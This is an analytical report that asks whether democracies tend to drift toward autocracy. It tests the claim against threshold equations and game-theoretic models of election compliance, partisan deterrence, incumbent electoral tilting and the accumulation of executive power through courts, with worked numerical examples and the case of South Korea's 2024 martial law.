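# Are democracies stable? How to judge the claim that they drift toward autocracy

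## Stating the claim: what a stable democracy would be

The study of democratic stability asks how long democracies last, why some of them fall and what brings them back. For most of the twentieth century, researchers looked mainly at changes from dictatorship to democracy, because these were more common than changes the other way. Interest has since shifted to how democracies fail. *Stability of democracies* (Wiesner, Birdi and colleagues, 2018) reports around 1,500 press articles about a "threat to democracy" from 1970 to 2010, and more than 1,700 in the eight years after. Press attention is weak evidence of how stable democracies are. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a review of mathematical models, treats it as an open question whether countries now leave democracy more often than they enter it.

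One argument for worry, whatever the current news, is that small departures from democracy tend to grow. A government that packs a court or pressures a broadcaster, for example, gains an advantage that makes the next step easier. The argument also holds that autocracies have no equal tendency to slip back toward democracy, so most countries eventually end up autocratic. In this form it fits almost any history, because a fall counts as confirmation and a recovery can be dismissed as temporary. To test it, we have to define democracy and stability and specify which departures are supposed to grow.

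### Democracy and departures from it

The political scientist Adam Przeworski has long defended a minimal definition of democracy. In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, Przeworski (2024) requires only that citizens can freely choose and remove their governments. In practice, this means that governments can lose elections and that they leave office when they do. Maximal definitions add justice, equality or good policy. Because people disagree about those values, every bitter policy dispute starts to look like democratic decline under a maximal definition. Przeworski gives the example of a French immigration law that he finds repulsive but does not call antidemocratic on that ground. The minimal definition also indirectly requires free speech, neutral election officials and predictable law, because citizens cannot remove a government without them.

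In practice, it is hard to tell whether a government *can* lose an election until it does. Bas and Stone discuss a strict rule that Przeworski once used, which counts a country as democratic only after the opposition has taken power peacefully. The rule rarely counts a non-democracy as a democracy, but it excludes many real democracies. Some government measures are also hard to classify under any rule. Przeworski notes that Silvio Berlusconi in Italy (2006) and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey (2014) both made it possible or easier for citizens abroad to vote. Both spoke of extending rights but also wanted the votes, and the move backfired for Berlusconi but helped Erdoğan.

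This report distinguishes backsliding from autocratization. Backsliding happens when an elected government removes the constraints that hold it to account. This definition comes from Grillo and colleagues, who avoid the word "erosion" because it suggests a process that nobody chose. Autocratization is broader and covers any substantial decline in a country's level of democracy, whatever its starting point. A military coup against an elected government and a dictator's closure of the last opposition newspaper are both autocratization but not backsliding. Usage varies, and Grillo and colleagues reserve "autocratization" for changes inside regimes that are already autocratic.

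### Three things "stable" can mean

A rule is self-enforcing when each party obeys it because, given what the others do, obeying serves that party better than breaking the rule. Election losers accept the result because they expect a fair chance next time and expect to do worse by fighting. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* cites Przeworski's similar description of a "consolidated" democracy, in which the losers want only to try again under the same rules.

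A state of a system is dynamically stable when the system returns to it after a small disturbance. Wiesner and colleagues give the example of a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room cools and so restores the temperature. Their example of the reverse is melting polar ice, since less ice means more warming, which melts more ice. A stable state's basin of attraction is the range of positions from which the system returns to that state. In politics, a restoring force would be anything that grows stronger as democracy declines and pushes it back up.

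Finally, a stable democracy may be one that lasts a long time. Przeworski (1999), in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, calculates a regime's expected life as the inverse of its yearly risk of collapse, so a constant risk of 1 percent gives an expected life of 100 years. About four in ten democracies with that risk would still collapse within 50 years.

A democracy can have one of these properties without the others. It may last a long time only because it never faced a serious shock, even if it had no tendency to recover from one. Another might recover from every small crisis and still collapse early because large ones are frequent. Self-enforcement describes incentives under present conditions, which can change. Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A theory of endogenous institutional change*, call an institution self-reinforcing if its own workings widen the range of situations in which people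 have reason to obey it, and self-undermining if they narrow that range. The drift argument is therefore compatible with democracy being self-enforcing today, because it claims that governing under the rules gives incumbents the means to change the incentives to obey them.

"Unstable" is just as ambiguous. *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics* (Gros, 2017) asks whether advanced democracies are inherently unstable and uses a model to argue for a qualified yes. In the model, institutions follow voters' values with a four-year lag, and the more democracy voters have, the less they want to add. If voters react sharply enough to deviations, the system never settles and circles its resting point about once every 25 years. If they react less sharply, it does settle, but may take three decades to recover from a shock. Neither outcome is a slide into autocracy, so the model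 doesn't support the drift argument.

### A threshold, with numbers

Let x stand for a country's level of democracy, from 0 (full autocracy) to 1 (full democracy), and let its rate of change be

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − a), with a = 0.6.

The factors x and (1 − x) make the rate zero at 0 and 1, and the sign of (x − a) sets the direction. At 0.9 the rate is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.027, so the country climbs back toward 1. At 0.5 it is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.025, so the country slides toward 0. At exactly 0.6 the rate is zero, but this balance is unstable, because a country at 0.61 drifts up and one at 0.59 drifts down, both speeding up at first. So 0.6 is the threshold below which further decline is expected.

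Autocracy and democracy are both dynamically stable in this model. Autocracy has the larger basin, 60 percent of the scale, but that follows from setting a at 0.6, not from evidence about the world. The units of time are also arbitrary. The equation doesn't model people's decisions explicitly, and the sign of (x − a) stands in for all the choices that Grillo and colleagues emphasize.

Real democracies partly fit this description. *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes* (Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings for 1900 to 2021 from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy, a University of Gothenburg project that scores countries from expert ratings and factual data). It places each country on a two-dimensional map of regimes and measures how long the country stayed near one spot. Since 1960, countries have stayed longest at the democratic and autocratic extremes. Before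 1930, colonies and monarchies also formed a durable zone in the middle, which disappeared by mid-century. Only the democratic zone lasts through the whole period. *Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion* (2024) similarly reports that consolidated democracies barely move, while electoral autocracies close to breakdown move fast.

The equation implies that a democracy comes back after a disturbance, which is a stronger claim than that it stays put, and the most direct evidence is against it. Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, used the Polity scores of 195 countries from 1800 to 2018, which run from −10 to +10, to estimate the chance of moving from each score to every other in a year. The average yearly change follows an S-shaped curve like the one above, but with the sign reversed. Countries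 on the democratic side tend to lose points and countries on the autocratic side tend to gain them, so both drift toward the middle.

That result does not show a force pulling toward the middle either. Klimm points out that the curve would appear even if countries at the extremes simply changed score less often. If a country at +8 changes score and is equally likely to land on any other, it falls on average, because eighteen scores lie below it and only two above. Averages over two centuries also combine countries that may have different thresholds, if they have any. The threshold picture should therefore be treated as a hypothesis that needs evidence. It is still useful, because anyone who uses it has to choose between claims that the loose version of the argument treats as one.

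### The argument and its three versions

Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Every democracy sooner or later departs a little from its own rules.
2. A departure gives those in power an advantage that makes the next one easier or more likely. This is compounding.
3. Whatever pushes back, such as voters, courts or rival parties, does not grow fast enough to cancel the advantage.
4. Autocracies move back toward democracy less readily than democracies move away from it.

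Therefore, given time, most countries become autocracies.

Premise 2 has a serious precedent in Przeworski, who argues that a dictator who controls every matter left open by an agreement enjoys "increasing returns to power" and will use them to weaken his rivals, so no bargain with him holds. But he uses this to explain why parties prefer to take turns in office, and taking turns interrupts the compounding of power. Formal models can show when this interruption works. The argument depends mostly on Premise 3, and its three versions differ mainly in how much of the scale they apply that premise to.

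Version 1 is the claim that every deviation grows. In the equation this is a = 1, which leaves dx/dt = −x(1 − x)², negative everywhere between 0 and 1. A country at 0.99 loses about 0.0001 per unit of time, one at 0.9 loses 0.009, and one at 0.7 loses 0.063. Decline starts too slowly to notice and then accelerates, so a few quiet decades are poor evidence against this version. It would be refuted by a body of cases in which democracies suffered small declines and then typically recovered by their own means. The declines must be real, because scores contain error, and a country rated too low one year will seem to recover the next even if nothing has changed. Larger recoveries count as well. ECPS's *Professor Przeworski*, an interview in which he denies that there is a worldwide crisis of democracy, cites recent elections in Poland and Brazil as examples of self-correction. A defender of Version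 1 can reply that these are pauses, but then has to say how long a pause may last before it counts as a recovery.

Version 2 is the claim that only deviations past a threshold grow, as in the equation with a = 0.6. On its own it implies no general drift, because a country above 0.6 goes back to 1 and stays there, so proving version 2 would not prove the conclusion. Version 2 would be refuted if countries well below any proposed threshold recovered about as often as they kept falling. The threshold has to be fixed before that test. Otherwise a defender can say that every country that recovered had never crossed it, which makes the claim true by definition. Klimm's reversed curve is evidence against version 2, but it averages over very different countries, which limits how much it can show.

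Version 3 adds chance. Democracies recover from small deviations, but shocks eventually push them below the threshold, and returns are rarer than falls. Suppose a country again starts at 0.9. A shock of 0.2 takes it to 0.7, from where it can recover. If a second shock of the same size follows soon after, the country falls to 0.5 and slides toward autocracy. If the second shock comes later, the country has recovered enough to stay above the threshold. A single shock of 0.35 is enough to push it below. The measured pattern of change fits this version better than it fits a smooth slide, since Uhlig and colleagues find long periods of little change broken by rare, very large jumps. These include jumps toward autocracy in Germany in 1933 and Chile in 1973, and one toward democracy in Japan after the Second World War.

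Version 3 is the hardest to refute with evidence from a single country, because a democracy that has survived may only have been lucky so far. Testing it requires estimates of how likely a democracy is to fall in a given year and how likely an autocracy is to return to democracy. If returns are at least as likely as falls, autocracies do not come to predominate and version 3 fails, however many democracies fall. It also fails if the risk of falling approaches zero as democracies age or grow rich. Klimm's simulations count against version 3, since the median full democracy takes 244 years to cross into the autocratic half of the scale, while the median full autocracy takes 69 years to cross into the democratic half. There are reasons to doubt both numbers. His data cover 219 years, so no country in them could have been observed staying democratic for 244, and Klimm himself says that two centuries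 of democratic success probably inflate the estimated chances of movement toward democracy.

### Whether two centuries are long enough

*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) starts from the fact that dictatorship was the normal form of government for nearly all of the five thousand years since the first states appeared. Some small Greek states came close to democracy for a couple of hundred years and then lost it. States with democratic features tended to lose them as they grew or came under the control of larger neighbours. The present rise of democracy is about two centuries old, and trends of that length often reverse. European witch-hunting, for example, took off in the early sixteenth century and had nearly vanished by the early eighteenth. Other trends have lasted, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam. Garfinkel thinks it would be a mistake to be strongly optimistic based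 on the trend alone.

He adds a reason why this trend might be temporary. Following the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, he suggests that industrialization made elites less afraid of how ordinary people would vote, because factories are harder to seize and divide than estates. It may also have made elites more afraid that people without a vote would revolt, because cities and mass armies make revolt easier. Democracy would then depend on conditions that might not last, and he thinks automation could end them. He warns that many historical cases do not fit this explanation and that it leaves out culture.

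In the terms of the equation, Garfinkel's worry is that *a* changes, not that small departures grow. If *a* rises from 0.6 to 0.95, a country at 0.9 that was recovering starts to slide, even though it has broken no rules. Evidence from the last two centuries could refute all three versions without refuting this worry, because the worry is about what happens once the conditions of those centuries are gone.

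One commenter on the essay argued that the research on backsliding should make people more optimistic than Garfinkel is. Consolidated democracies look fairly resilient to coups, and perhaps to takeover by incumbents. By the time a democracy has consolidated, its norms, institutions, distribution of power and the role of its army have all shifted in ways that help it persist. *Debate*, a 2022 article in the *Journal of Democracy* on why democracies survive, argues that even with overreaching executives and rancorous parties, the oldest democracies are unlikely to become autocracies unless material conditions permit it. *The End of History Revisited*, in the same journal, warns that forecasts of the end of the democratic era may be as rash as the triumphant forecasts of the 1990s.

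Garfinkel answered that such research is better for judging a particular country, or the next decade, than for judging centuries. He doubted that any stickiness would outlast the conditions that let democracy emerge, and expected the causes of emergence and persistence to overlap heavily. The reader agreed that wealth and growth contribute to both but disagreed about the rest, because an existing democracy no longer has to get an autocratic elite to accept democracy. The threshold picture is consistent with both positions. If the threshold a is 0.95, hardly any autocracy would climb far enough to become a democracy, but a country already at 0.98 would still recover from small disturbances. How reassuring this is depends on how many democracies are that high and how large the next shock is.

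## Checking why governments accept elections they lose

The threshold equation does not explain why a government that has lost an election leaves office. The day after the vote, it still commands the army, the police and the treasury. Game theorists have built several models in which the government leaves because leaving serves it better than staying. These models bear on Premise 3 of the drift argument, since fear of a fight, a revolt or revenge could push a government back toward the rules when it departs from them.

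### The loser's calculation

Przeworski, who first made the argument in 1991, compares an election to a coin toss. The loser accepts the result for a chance to win later. The winner would do better in the short run by holding no more elections, but may prefer leaving office peacefully to provoking violent resistance.

Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, turns this into an inequality. Holding office for one term is worth 1. A party wins each election with probability p. If it fights instead, it takes power for good with probability q, but the fight destroys a share α of what office is worth. Each later term counts for δ times as much as the one before it. Before the vote, a party prefers an election to a fight if p ≥ (1 − α)q. A party that has just lost is worse placed, because it gets nothing this term. Waiting is worth δp/(1 − δ) to it and fighting is worth (1 − α)q/(1 − δ), so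 it complies if

δp ≥ (1 − α)q.

For an opposition party with p = 0.4, q = 0.5, α = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, waiting is worth 3.6 and fighting 3.5, so the party accepts defeat. If a fight destroyed 20 percent of the prize instead of 30, fighting would be worth 4.0 and the party would rebel.

If the same party is in government when it loses, it controls the army, so its chance of winning a fight (q) is 0.8. Fighting is then worth 5.6 and waiting 3.6, so the party refuses to leave office unless a fight would destroy at least 55 percent of the prize. Governments therefore have less reason than opposition parties to accept defeat. For them to accept it, something has to lower their chance of winning a fight or increase what they would lose by fighting.

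The inequality also limits how much the government can cheat before the opposition fights. With the first set of numbers, the opposition complies as long as its chance of winning is at least 39 percent. Suppose the government adds some electoral tilt, so that part of its chance of staying in office doesn't depend on voters' support. If that cuts the opposition's chance from 40 to 38 percent, the opposition fights. But the limit depends on q. If the government has also won over the officers, so that q is 0.1, the opposition still complies when its chance is just 8 percent. Everyone then obeys the result and nobody would gain by doing otherwise, even though the government is very unlikely to lose. So losers' compliance isn't enough to show that a country is still a democracy, even in the minimal sense.

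### How income and stakes change the answer

Income has no effect in the inequality as it stands, because doubling the value of office doubles both sides. Yet Przeworski (2005), in *Democracy as an equilibrium*, starts from the observation that democracy is fragile in poor countries and secure in developed ones. In his model, parties propose redistributions of income, see who has won, and then either comply or start a struggle for dictatorship. He concludes that parties in developed societies risk too much by turning against democracy. Rich countries can also redistribute more income without provoking a struggle, and the parties' own calculations set the limit without the need for a constitution.

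A small change to the inequality gives a simplified version of this. Let y be what a party's supporters earn each term whoever governs, and s the extra that comes with office. A fight destroys a share α of both. The loser now complies if

αy + δps ≥ (1 − α)qs.

The new term, αy, is the part of ordinary earnings that a fight would destroy. For the same defeated government, with q = 0.8, s = 1 and y = 0.5, the left side is 0.51 and the right side is 0.56, so it fights. If y rises to 1, the left side becomes 0.66 and the government leaves. Lower stakes have the same effect. If y stays at 0.5 but s falls to 0.5, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.28, so the government leaves.

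If y and s grow in the same proportion, though, nothing changes. By this reasoning, wealth protects democracy only where much of it is outside the government's control, so an oil boom whose revenue goes through the treasury may not help. There is evidence for at least the general link between wealth and democratic survival. SSRC's *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution* cites an estimate that democracies survive indefinitely when income per person is above $6,055 in 1985 dollars.

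Fearon's deeper objection to Przeworski's account is that it gives no reason to hold elections. A real coin toss would share out power just as well, and perhaps better, because the parties could set the odds to match their military strength. And if the parties can divide the prize, one could govern permanently and pay the other to accept this. Przeworski answers that a bargain with a permanent ruler would not hold, so the parties have to take turns. Fearon finds elections "bizarrely elaborate" for that purpose. The dispute matters here because Fearon's own account, unlike a lottery, gives voters something to defend and a part in defending it.

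### Why citizens need a signal

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 2014, first published in 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem. A ruler can violate the rights of either of two groups of citizens. Each group loses something by challenging the ruler, and the challenge works only if both groups join it. A group may defend the other even when it profits from the violation, because it expects that the other group won't help it later if it doesn't.

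Fearon extends the model to any number of citizens. Suppose a ruler has 100 to distribute each period among ten citizens, with δ = 0.9 as before. If she takes everything, the citizens depose her and she ends with 100. Keeping 10 in every period is also worth 100 to her today, so the citizens can hold her to giving away 90, or 9 each. If she breaks the bargain, a citizen who joins a successful revolt gets back 9 a period from the next period on. That is worth 81 to him, so he will bear a cost of up to 81 to join.

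Dictatorship is also self-enforcing with the same numbers. If nobody expects anyone else to protest, a lone protester ends up worse off and achieves nothing, and the ruler keeps all 100. The model shows how citizens can restrain a ruler, but it doesn't predict that they will. Anyone who applies it to a country needs separate evidence that people there expect one another to protest.

That expectation is hard to sustain when each citizen sees only his own share. Fearon proves that if protests go unnoticed below some minimum size greater than one person, citizens get nothing as long as there is no unrest. Elections solve the problem in two ways. Everyone can see whether an election is held on time, so cancelling one alerts all citizens at once. The vote count also pools what each citizen privately knows about the government's performance. Citizens who disagree about almost everything need only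 share the expectation that they will act if the government cancels the vote or stays in office after losing.

Elections also prevent needless revolts. Suppose one period in ten goes badly through bad luck, and a single citizen cannot tell bad luck from theft. He can depose the ruler alone, but revolting lowers his payoff by 50. Without elections, he has to revolt after every bad period to keep rulers honest, and his payoff averages 67.9 per period. With elections, he votes the ruler out, and she leaves because he would revolt if she stayed. His payoff then averages 72.9 per period.

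Fearon cites the years 1989 to 1992 as evidence that coordination matters. Democracies rose from about a third of the world's countries to almost half in that period, and 18 of the 31 transitions took place outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. He thinks it very unlikely that so many countries crossed some threshold of income or equality at the same time, and more likely that people copied what they saw others do. He doesn't claim that his models explain how such waves spread. The example is also about countries becoming democracies, which may differ from remaining democracies.

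### Flagrant and gradual breaches

Fearon calls subtle fraud and pressure on the media the potential "Achilles' Heel" of this solution. A government can charge one opposition figure with a crime, buy a broadcaster, fill an electoral commission with its supporters and add false votes in a few places. Each step is too small for everyone to recognize it as the signal to act.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a country has ten organised groups, and six must act together to stop the government. If the government cancels an election, each group has a 95 percent chance of recognising a breach, and at least six will almost certainly do so. If it packs a commission, each group has a 40 percent chance of recognising a breach, and the chance that at least six do is about 17 percent. The true chance of resistance is lower in both cases, because each group must also believe that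 the others have seen the breach, and that belief is weakest when the breach is ambiguous.

Gradual subversion is still risky for a government. If each step has the same, independent chance of meeting resistance, ten such steps carry about an 84 percent chance of meeting it at least once. But a government that captures the broadcaster at step two has probably made resistance to step three less likely, which is the compounding that the drift argument describes.

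Fearon suggests that election monitors can help by sending a clearer signal. He cites a study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which observers went to polling stations more or less at random. The incumbent did almost 6 percent worse on average where observers were present. This is good evidence that observers reduce fraud at the stations they visit, but it doesn't show that citizens act on what observers report. Fearon also passes on a warning that the spread of monitoring groups often confuses the signal.

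South Korea is a recent case of a flagrant breach. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. The decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, and soldiers entered the parliament building. The constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Within about three hours, 190 of the 300 members, including some from Yoon's own party, had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end it. A crowd protested outside. Yoon complied before dawn. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him in April 2025, and a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection.

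The coordination models fit that night well. Everyone received the same signal at the same moment, and the constitution already specified the response, so legislators did not have to guess what their colleagues would treat as a breach. Agreement was weaker afterwards, and a first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because most of his party walked out before the vote. A single case is not enough to separate the effect of coordination from that of other causes, such as soldiers' reluctance to use force. It also gives little reason to expect the same response to a government that spends four years filling courts and commissions.

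### Deterrence between parties

The rival party may notice gradual breaches that the public misses, and it can retaliate when it next holds power. Helmke, Kroeger and Paine argue in *Democracy by Deterrence* (2021) that fear of retaliation keeps parties from using every legal means of tilting elections. Gaps in constitutions let a party in power redraw districts or change voting rules without breaking the law. The law still limits how far each party can go, and so determines what each should expect if restraint ends.

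Grillo and colleagues give a simplified form of the model. If both parties hold back, each has an even chance of governing in any term. A governing party that tilts raises its chance of keeping office above one half. Once either party tilts, both tilt whenever they govern from then on. Restraint can last in this model if neither party can tilt very far and both can tilt about equally far.

The threat of retaliation is not enough on its own. Suppose holding office is worth 1 per term and mutual tilting doesn't reduce that value. Then whatever one party loses the other gains, and if both can tilt equally, today's government benefits because it tilts first. With δ = 0.9, mutual restraint is worth 5.5 to the party in office. If each party can raise its chance of keeping office to 70 percent, mutual tilting is worth 5.78 to today's government and 4.22 to the opposition. The government therefore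 gains 0.28 by tilting first, even if it knows its rival will retaliate forever.

So mutual tilting has to hurt both parties, even while they govern. Unrest, endless lawsuits and the loss of investors could plausibly do this. The harm must also come from the breakdown of restraint itself, because if a party could avoid it by holding back on its own, its threat to keep tilting would not be credible. The table gives the smallest loss per term, as a share of the value of office, that would deter party A when it governs.

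| A's chance of keeping office if it tilts | B's chance if it tilts | Value of mutual tilting to A | A's gain over restraint | Loss per term that deters A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 5.78 | 0.28 | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 6.79 | 1.29 | 13% |
| 85% | 55% | 7.89 | 2.39 | 24% |
| 55% | 85% | 3.67 | −1.83 | none needed |

Restraint needs modest capacities because the further both parties can tilt elections, the larger the loss needed to deter them. Unequal capacities undermine restraint more. The 70/70 and 85/55 percent rows have the same total, but the loss needed to deter A is more than eight times as large when A has the bigger share, because A has little to fear from B's retaliation. B would be worse off if it tilted first, even if tilting carried no direct penalty, but B's restraint doesn't help if A has no reason to hold back.

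Helmke and colleagues apply this to the United States. American law bars parties from writing statutes that target people by party, but it lets them require identification at the polls, exclude former felons and draw districts that weaken urban voters. These measures affect some social groups more heavily than others. As those groups sorted themselves into the two parties, the rules came to give Republicans more opportunity to tilt elections and less reason to fear retaliation, though nobody wrote them to favour a party. Kroeger adds, in the University of Rochester's *Why don’t all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?*, that Republicans would gain less from such tactics if race and party support were less closely linked.

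The state-level data show that the two parties' legal opportunities and strategies diverged in recent decades. The model predicts this, but so do other explanations, and Helmke and colleagues say they do not aim to rule them all out. The model also covers only countries where parties obey the courts. Its most useful lesson for the drift argument is that deterrence can fail because voters changed parties, even if no one has broken a rule.

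### Close elections and false alarms

An opposition can also warn the public, but it stands to gain from doing so. In a 2021 model by Miller, which Grillo and colleagues summarise, citizens cannot see whether the government is subverting democracy. The opposition gets an imperfect signal and can call on citizens to mobilise. If they overthrow the government, the opposition takes office, so it is tempted to raise false alarms.

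False alarms make the opposition's calls for protest less informative. Suppose that governments attempt subversion one time in five, and that the opposition's signal is right 90 percent of the time. If the opposition calls for protest only when its signal indicates subversion, the chance of subversion given a call is 69 percent. If it calls for protest every time, the chance is still 20 percent. Citizens who mobilise only when subversion is more likely than not should therefore act on a call only in the first case.

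Miller finds that democracy is stable only if elections are competitive. A government with almost no chance of winning can keep office only through subversion. When the government is nearly sure to win, the opposition has little hope at the polls and raises the alarm too often, and the government responds with frequent subversion. Przeworski's inequality supports the same conclusion, since a party has more reason to wait if it has a fair chance of winning the next election.

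In the model, democracy can become less stable when citizens are readier to mobilise for it, because the opposition is then more tempted to raise false alarms. But if citizens never mobilised, they would deter nobody. It helps to have a source of information that gains nothing from the government's fall, such as a court or an observer mission that both sides trust.

### Whether small deviations heal

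A self-enforcing democracy does not necessarily repair small deviations. In these models, what happens after a breach depends on whether anyone responds to it.

In Fearon's model with ten citizens, if a ruler takes too much and faces a general revolt, a new ruler takes over and returns to the old bargain. Democracy recovers, much as South Korea's did. If the citizens let the breach pass, the shared expectation is gone, and every ruler from then on takes everything. In the model of party deterrence, a single tilt ends restraint forever. Rulers and parties show restraint in these models partly because they expect a breakdown to be permanent. A model could instead have parties punish a breach for a few terms and then return to restraint, but we would need evidence to know whether real parties do this. Small breaches are the most likely to pass without a response, so the models are least reassuring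 about the steps that the drift argument is about.

Democracy's defenders may not prevail even if they have a standing advantage over those who disrupt it. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) models a population in which people copy whichever behaviour is doing well. Defenders of democratic institutions beat disruptors when only those two groups are present, but the model adds a third group that excuses norm-breaking and penalises those who confront it. Under some payoffs, disruption repeatedly becomes rare and then spreads again. Under others, the third group and the disruptors settle into a lasting mix and the defenders vanish. Topaz notes that nobody has directly tested whether people who excuse norm-breaking also resent confrontation, so the model shows that an advantage over disruptors doesn't guarantee the defenders' survival,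 but it isn't evidence about any actual country.

The error is easy to spot. When someone cites a self-enforcing equilibrium as a reason to expect a return to normal after a court is packed, a reader can check what happens in the model in the round after an unpunished breach, and whether the model lets an advantage grow. In the models of Przeworski, Fearon, and Helmke and colleagues, the odds of winning a fight, the number of citizens a revolt needs and each party's capacity to tilt elections stay fixed, whatever the government got away with last time.

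## Checking whether small steps toward autocracy compound

Three other models are closer to the drift argument than the models of why election losers comply. They describe an incumbent who tilts elections, an executive who wins new powers in court, and a government that censors the news to stay in office. Each has a version in which some change is permanent or lasts until voters remove the government. Anyone who uses these models should check whether that persistence is a result or an assumption.

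### An incumbent who tilts elections

In *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (2023), Luo and Przeworski ask how a government can bring about a catastrophe in small steps without the people it will harm reacting in time. As Grillo and colleagues describe the model, the incumbent starts with no electoral tilt, so voters who want him out can remove him with certainty. In each term he can choose to subvert democracy. If he does, the tilt moves to a random value between its present level and 1, and it never falls while he stays in office.

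The model allows many patterns of random steps. If the next level is equally likely to be any value between the present level and 1, a step on average halves the voters' chance of removing an incumbent they oppose. Starting from 100 percent, that chance averages 50 percent after one step, 25 percent after two and 12.5 percent after three, though half the time it is below 7 percent after three steps. If each step instead removes a tenth of the remaining chance, voters still have a 35 percent chance after ten steps.

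In both patterns, each step adds less tilt than the one before it. The process still compounds, because every step lowers the chance that voters can prevent the next one. How much this matters depends on the size of the steps. If voters oppose an incumbent at every election and he takes one random step before each, his chance of never losing office is e^(−r), where r is the chance that voters would remove him at the next election if he took no step before it. He starts at r = 1, so his chance of never losing is about 37 percent. Half of such incumbents lose the first election, and they make up about four in five of those who ever lose.

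Small steps give a very different result. Suppose voters support an incumbent through ten steps that each cut their remaining chance of removing him by a tenth, and then turn against him for good. He has a 65 percent chance of surviving the next election. But his chance of surviving that election and every later one is only about 2 percent, even if he takes another such step before each later election. Small steps therefore protect a government mainly while voters still support it. If they turn against it, it needs to take larger steps or stop holding elections to stay in power.

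### Why voters may allow it

Voters in this model value democracy only because it lets them replace politicians with better ones. Grillo and colleagues place policies on a line, with the voters at 0 and the incumbent somewhere between 0 and 1. Each new challenger is either at 0, like the voters, or at −1. The voters' loss is the square of the distance between 0 and the policy they get.

If the incumbent is at 0.5 and the challenger is at −1, voters lose 0.25 per term under the incumbent and 1 under the challenger. Removing the incumbent therefore leaves them 0.75 worse off this term, but makes it easier to choose a good challenger when one appears. If a good challenger appears in only one term in twenty, that benefit is small. Voters keep the incumbent even though they see what he is doing, and the tilt grows.

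An unpopular incumbent reaches the same result by another path. Voters oppose him no matter who runs against him, so he gains nothing by holding back and can stay in office only by tilting the election. In a December 2021 working-paper version, Luo and Przeworski call the popular incumbent's path "populism" and the unpopular incumbent's "polarization".

Democracy is safe in the model when opposing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to citizens. Voters can then make their support depend on the incumbent's restraint, and he has something to lose if they withdraw it. According to the published abstract, citizens must also let more appealing incumbents gain some security in office. So even a safe democracy can contain some tilt, and finding tilt in a country doesn't show that it will grow. Grillo and colleagues state the condition differently, requiring an unpopular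 incumbent and a challenger who is unlikely to be better, so it is best to work from the original paper.

The model is easy to misuse because it predicts backsliding at both high and low popularity. Almost any case will seem to confirm it if the analyst judges the leader's popularity after seeing the outcome. A fair test would measure both sides' popularity before the first step and define the middle range in advance.

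### An executive who wins new powers in court

Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2023), in *Executive absolutism*, ask whether a court can stop an executive who keeps claiming authority. Authority over a field such as immigration or trade runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In each period the executive claims a level and the court upholds or overturns the claim. In the working paper of 2020, Howell and colleagues give two rules on precedent:

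- If the court upholds a claim, the executive holds that authority for good, and every later court has to accept it.
- If the court overturns a claim, the executive keeps what she already had and can never gain more.

The executive always wants more authority. The court has an ideal level of executive authority, which rises in emergencies such as wars and economic slumps. Its loss is the square of the distance between the executive's actual authority and that ideal.

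Suppose the court's ordinary ideal is 0.3, the executive already has 0.4, and each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it. In 1% of periods, an emergency raises the court's ideal by 12, and in another 1%, conditions lower it by 12. A shift of 12 on a scale that ends at 1 means the court wants action very badly or wants the executive to do very little. In a quiet period, the executive claims 0.41.

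If the court upholds the claim and authority then stays at 0.41, the court loses an extra 0.0021 per period on average, or 0.021 in total. If it overturns the claim, it can never again grant full authority in an emergency. If an emergency came next period, granting full authority would gain the court about 9.4, net of the loss from leaving the executive with that authority forever. Multiplied by the 1 percent chance of an emergency and discounted by one period, that gain is 0.084. This is four times the loss from upholding the claim, so the court upholds it. Similar reasoning applies to the next small claim.

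Howell and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of the kind they study, authority eventually becomes complete. The court still constrains the executive from day to day. With the numbers above, it would overturn a claim to full authority unless an emergency raised the court's ideal by at least 4. But the executive knows this and asks only for what the court will accept, so the court never overturns anything. A long run of rulings in the executive's favour is therefore weak evidence that the court would approve every claim.

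The result holds only if severe emergencies are possible, though they can be arbitrarily rare. With a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible emergency must raise the court's ideal by more than 10. If the largest possible emergency is somewhat milder, authority is certain to grow only up to some level. Beyond that level the court may refuse any further increase, though Howell and colleagues cannot rule out that authority still becomes complete.

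Howell and colleagues also test two changes to the rules. In the first, two politicians compete for office and each dislikes authority in the other's hands. Authority still becomes complete unless incumbents are at a strong enough disadvantage in the next election. An executive who expects to lose may overreach on purpose, because a ruling against her also binds her successor. In the second, a rejection rules out only claims larger than the one that failed. The court still accepts some new claim in every situation, but they can show that authority becomes complete only if the executive is very patient or very impatient. The abstract published in 2023 is slightly more cautious than the working paper and describes the accumulation of authority as "often persistent".

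### What the court model assumes

No version of the model lets a court take back authority that it has affirmed. Howell and colleagues derive the growth of authority from the court's wish for flexibility, but they assume that authority is permanent once granted. They defend this assumption by pointing out that American courts hardly ever withdraw powers already granted to presidents. They also acknowledge that letting a court reverse itself after the executive had gained full authority would rule out permanent full authority by assumption. They would expect the same result if courts could revise precedents only rarely or with great difficulty, provided that full authority were still permanent once reached.

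Expiry dates can also keep new powers from compounding. The Roman Republic gave dictators extraordinary authority in emergencies, usually for six months. Howell and colleagues note that Romans used this arrangement for several centuries, but that Sulla abused it and Julius Caesar had the Senate make him dictator for life. This suggests that expiry dates can hold for a long time but are not guaranteed to.

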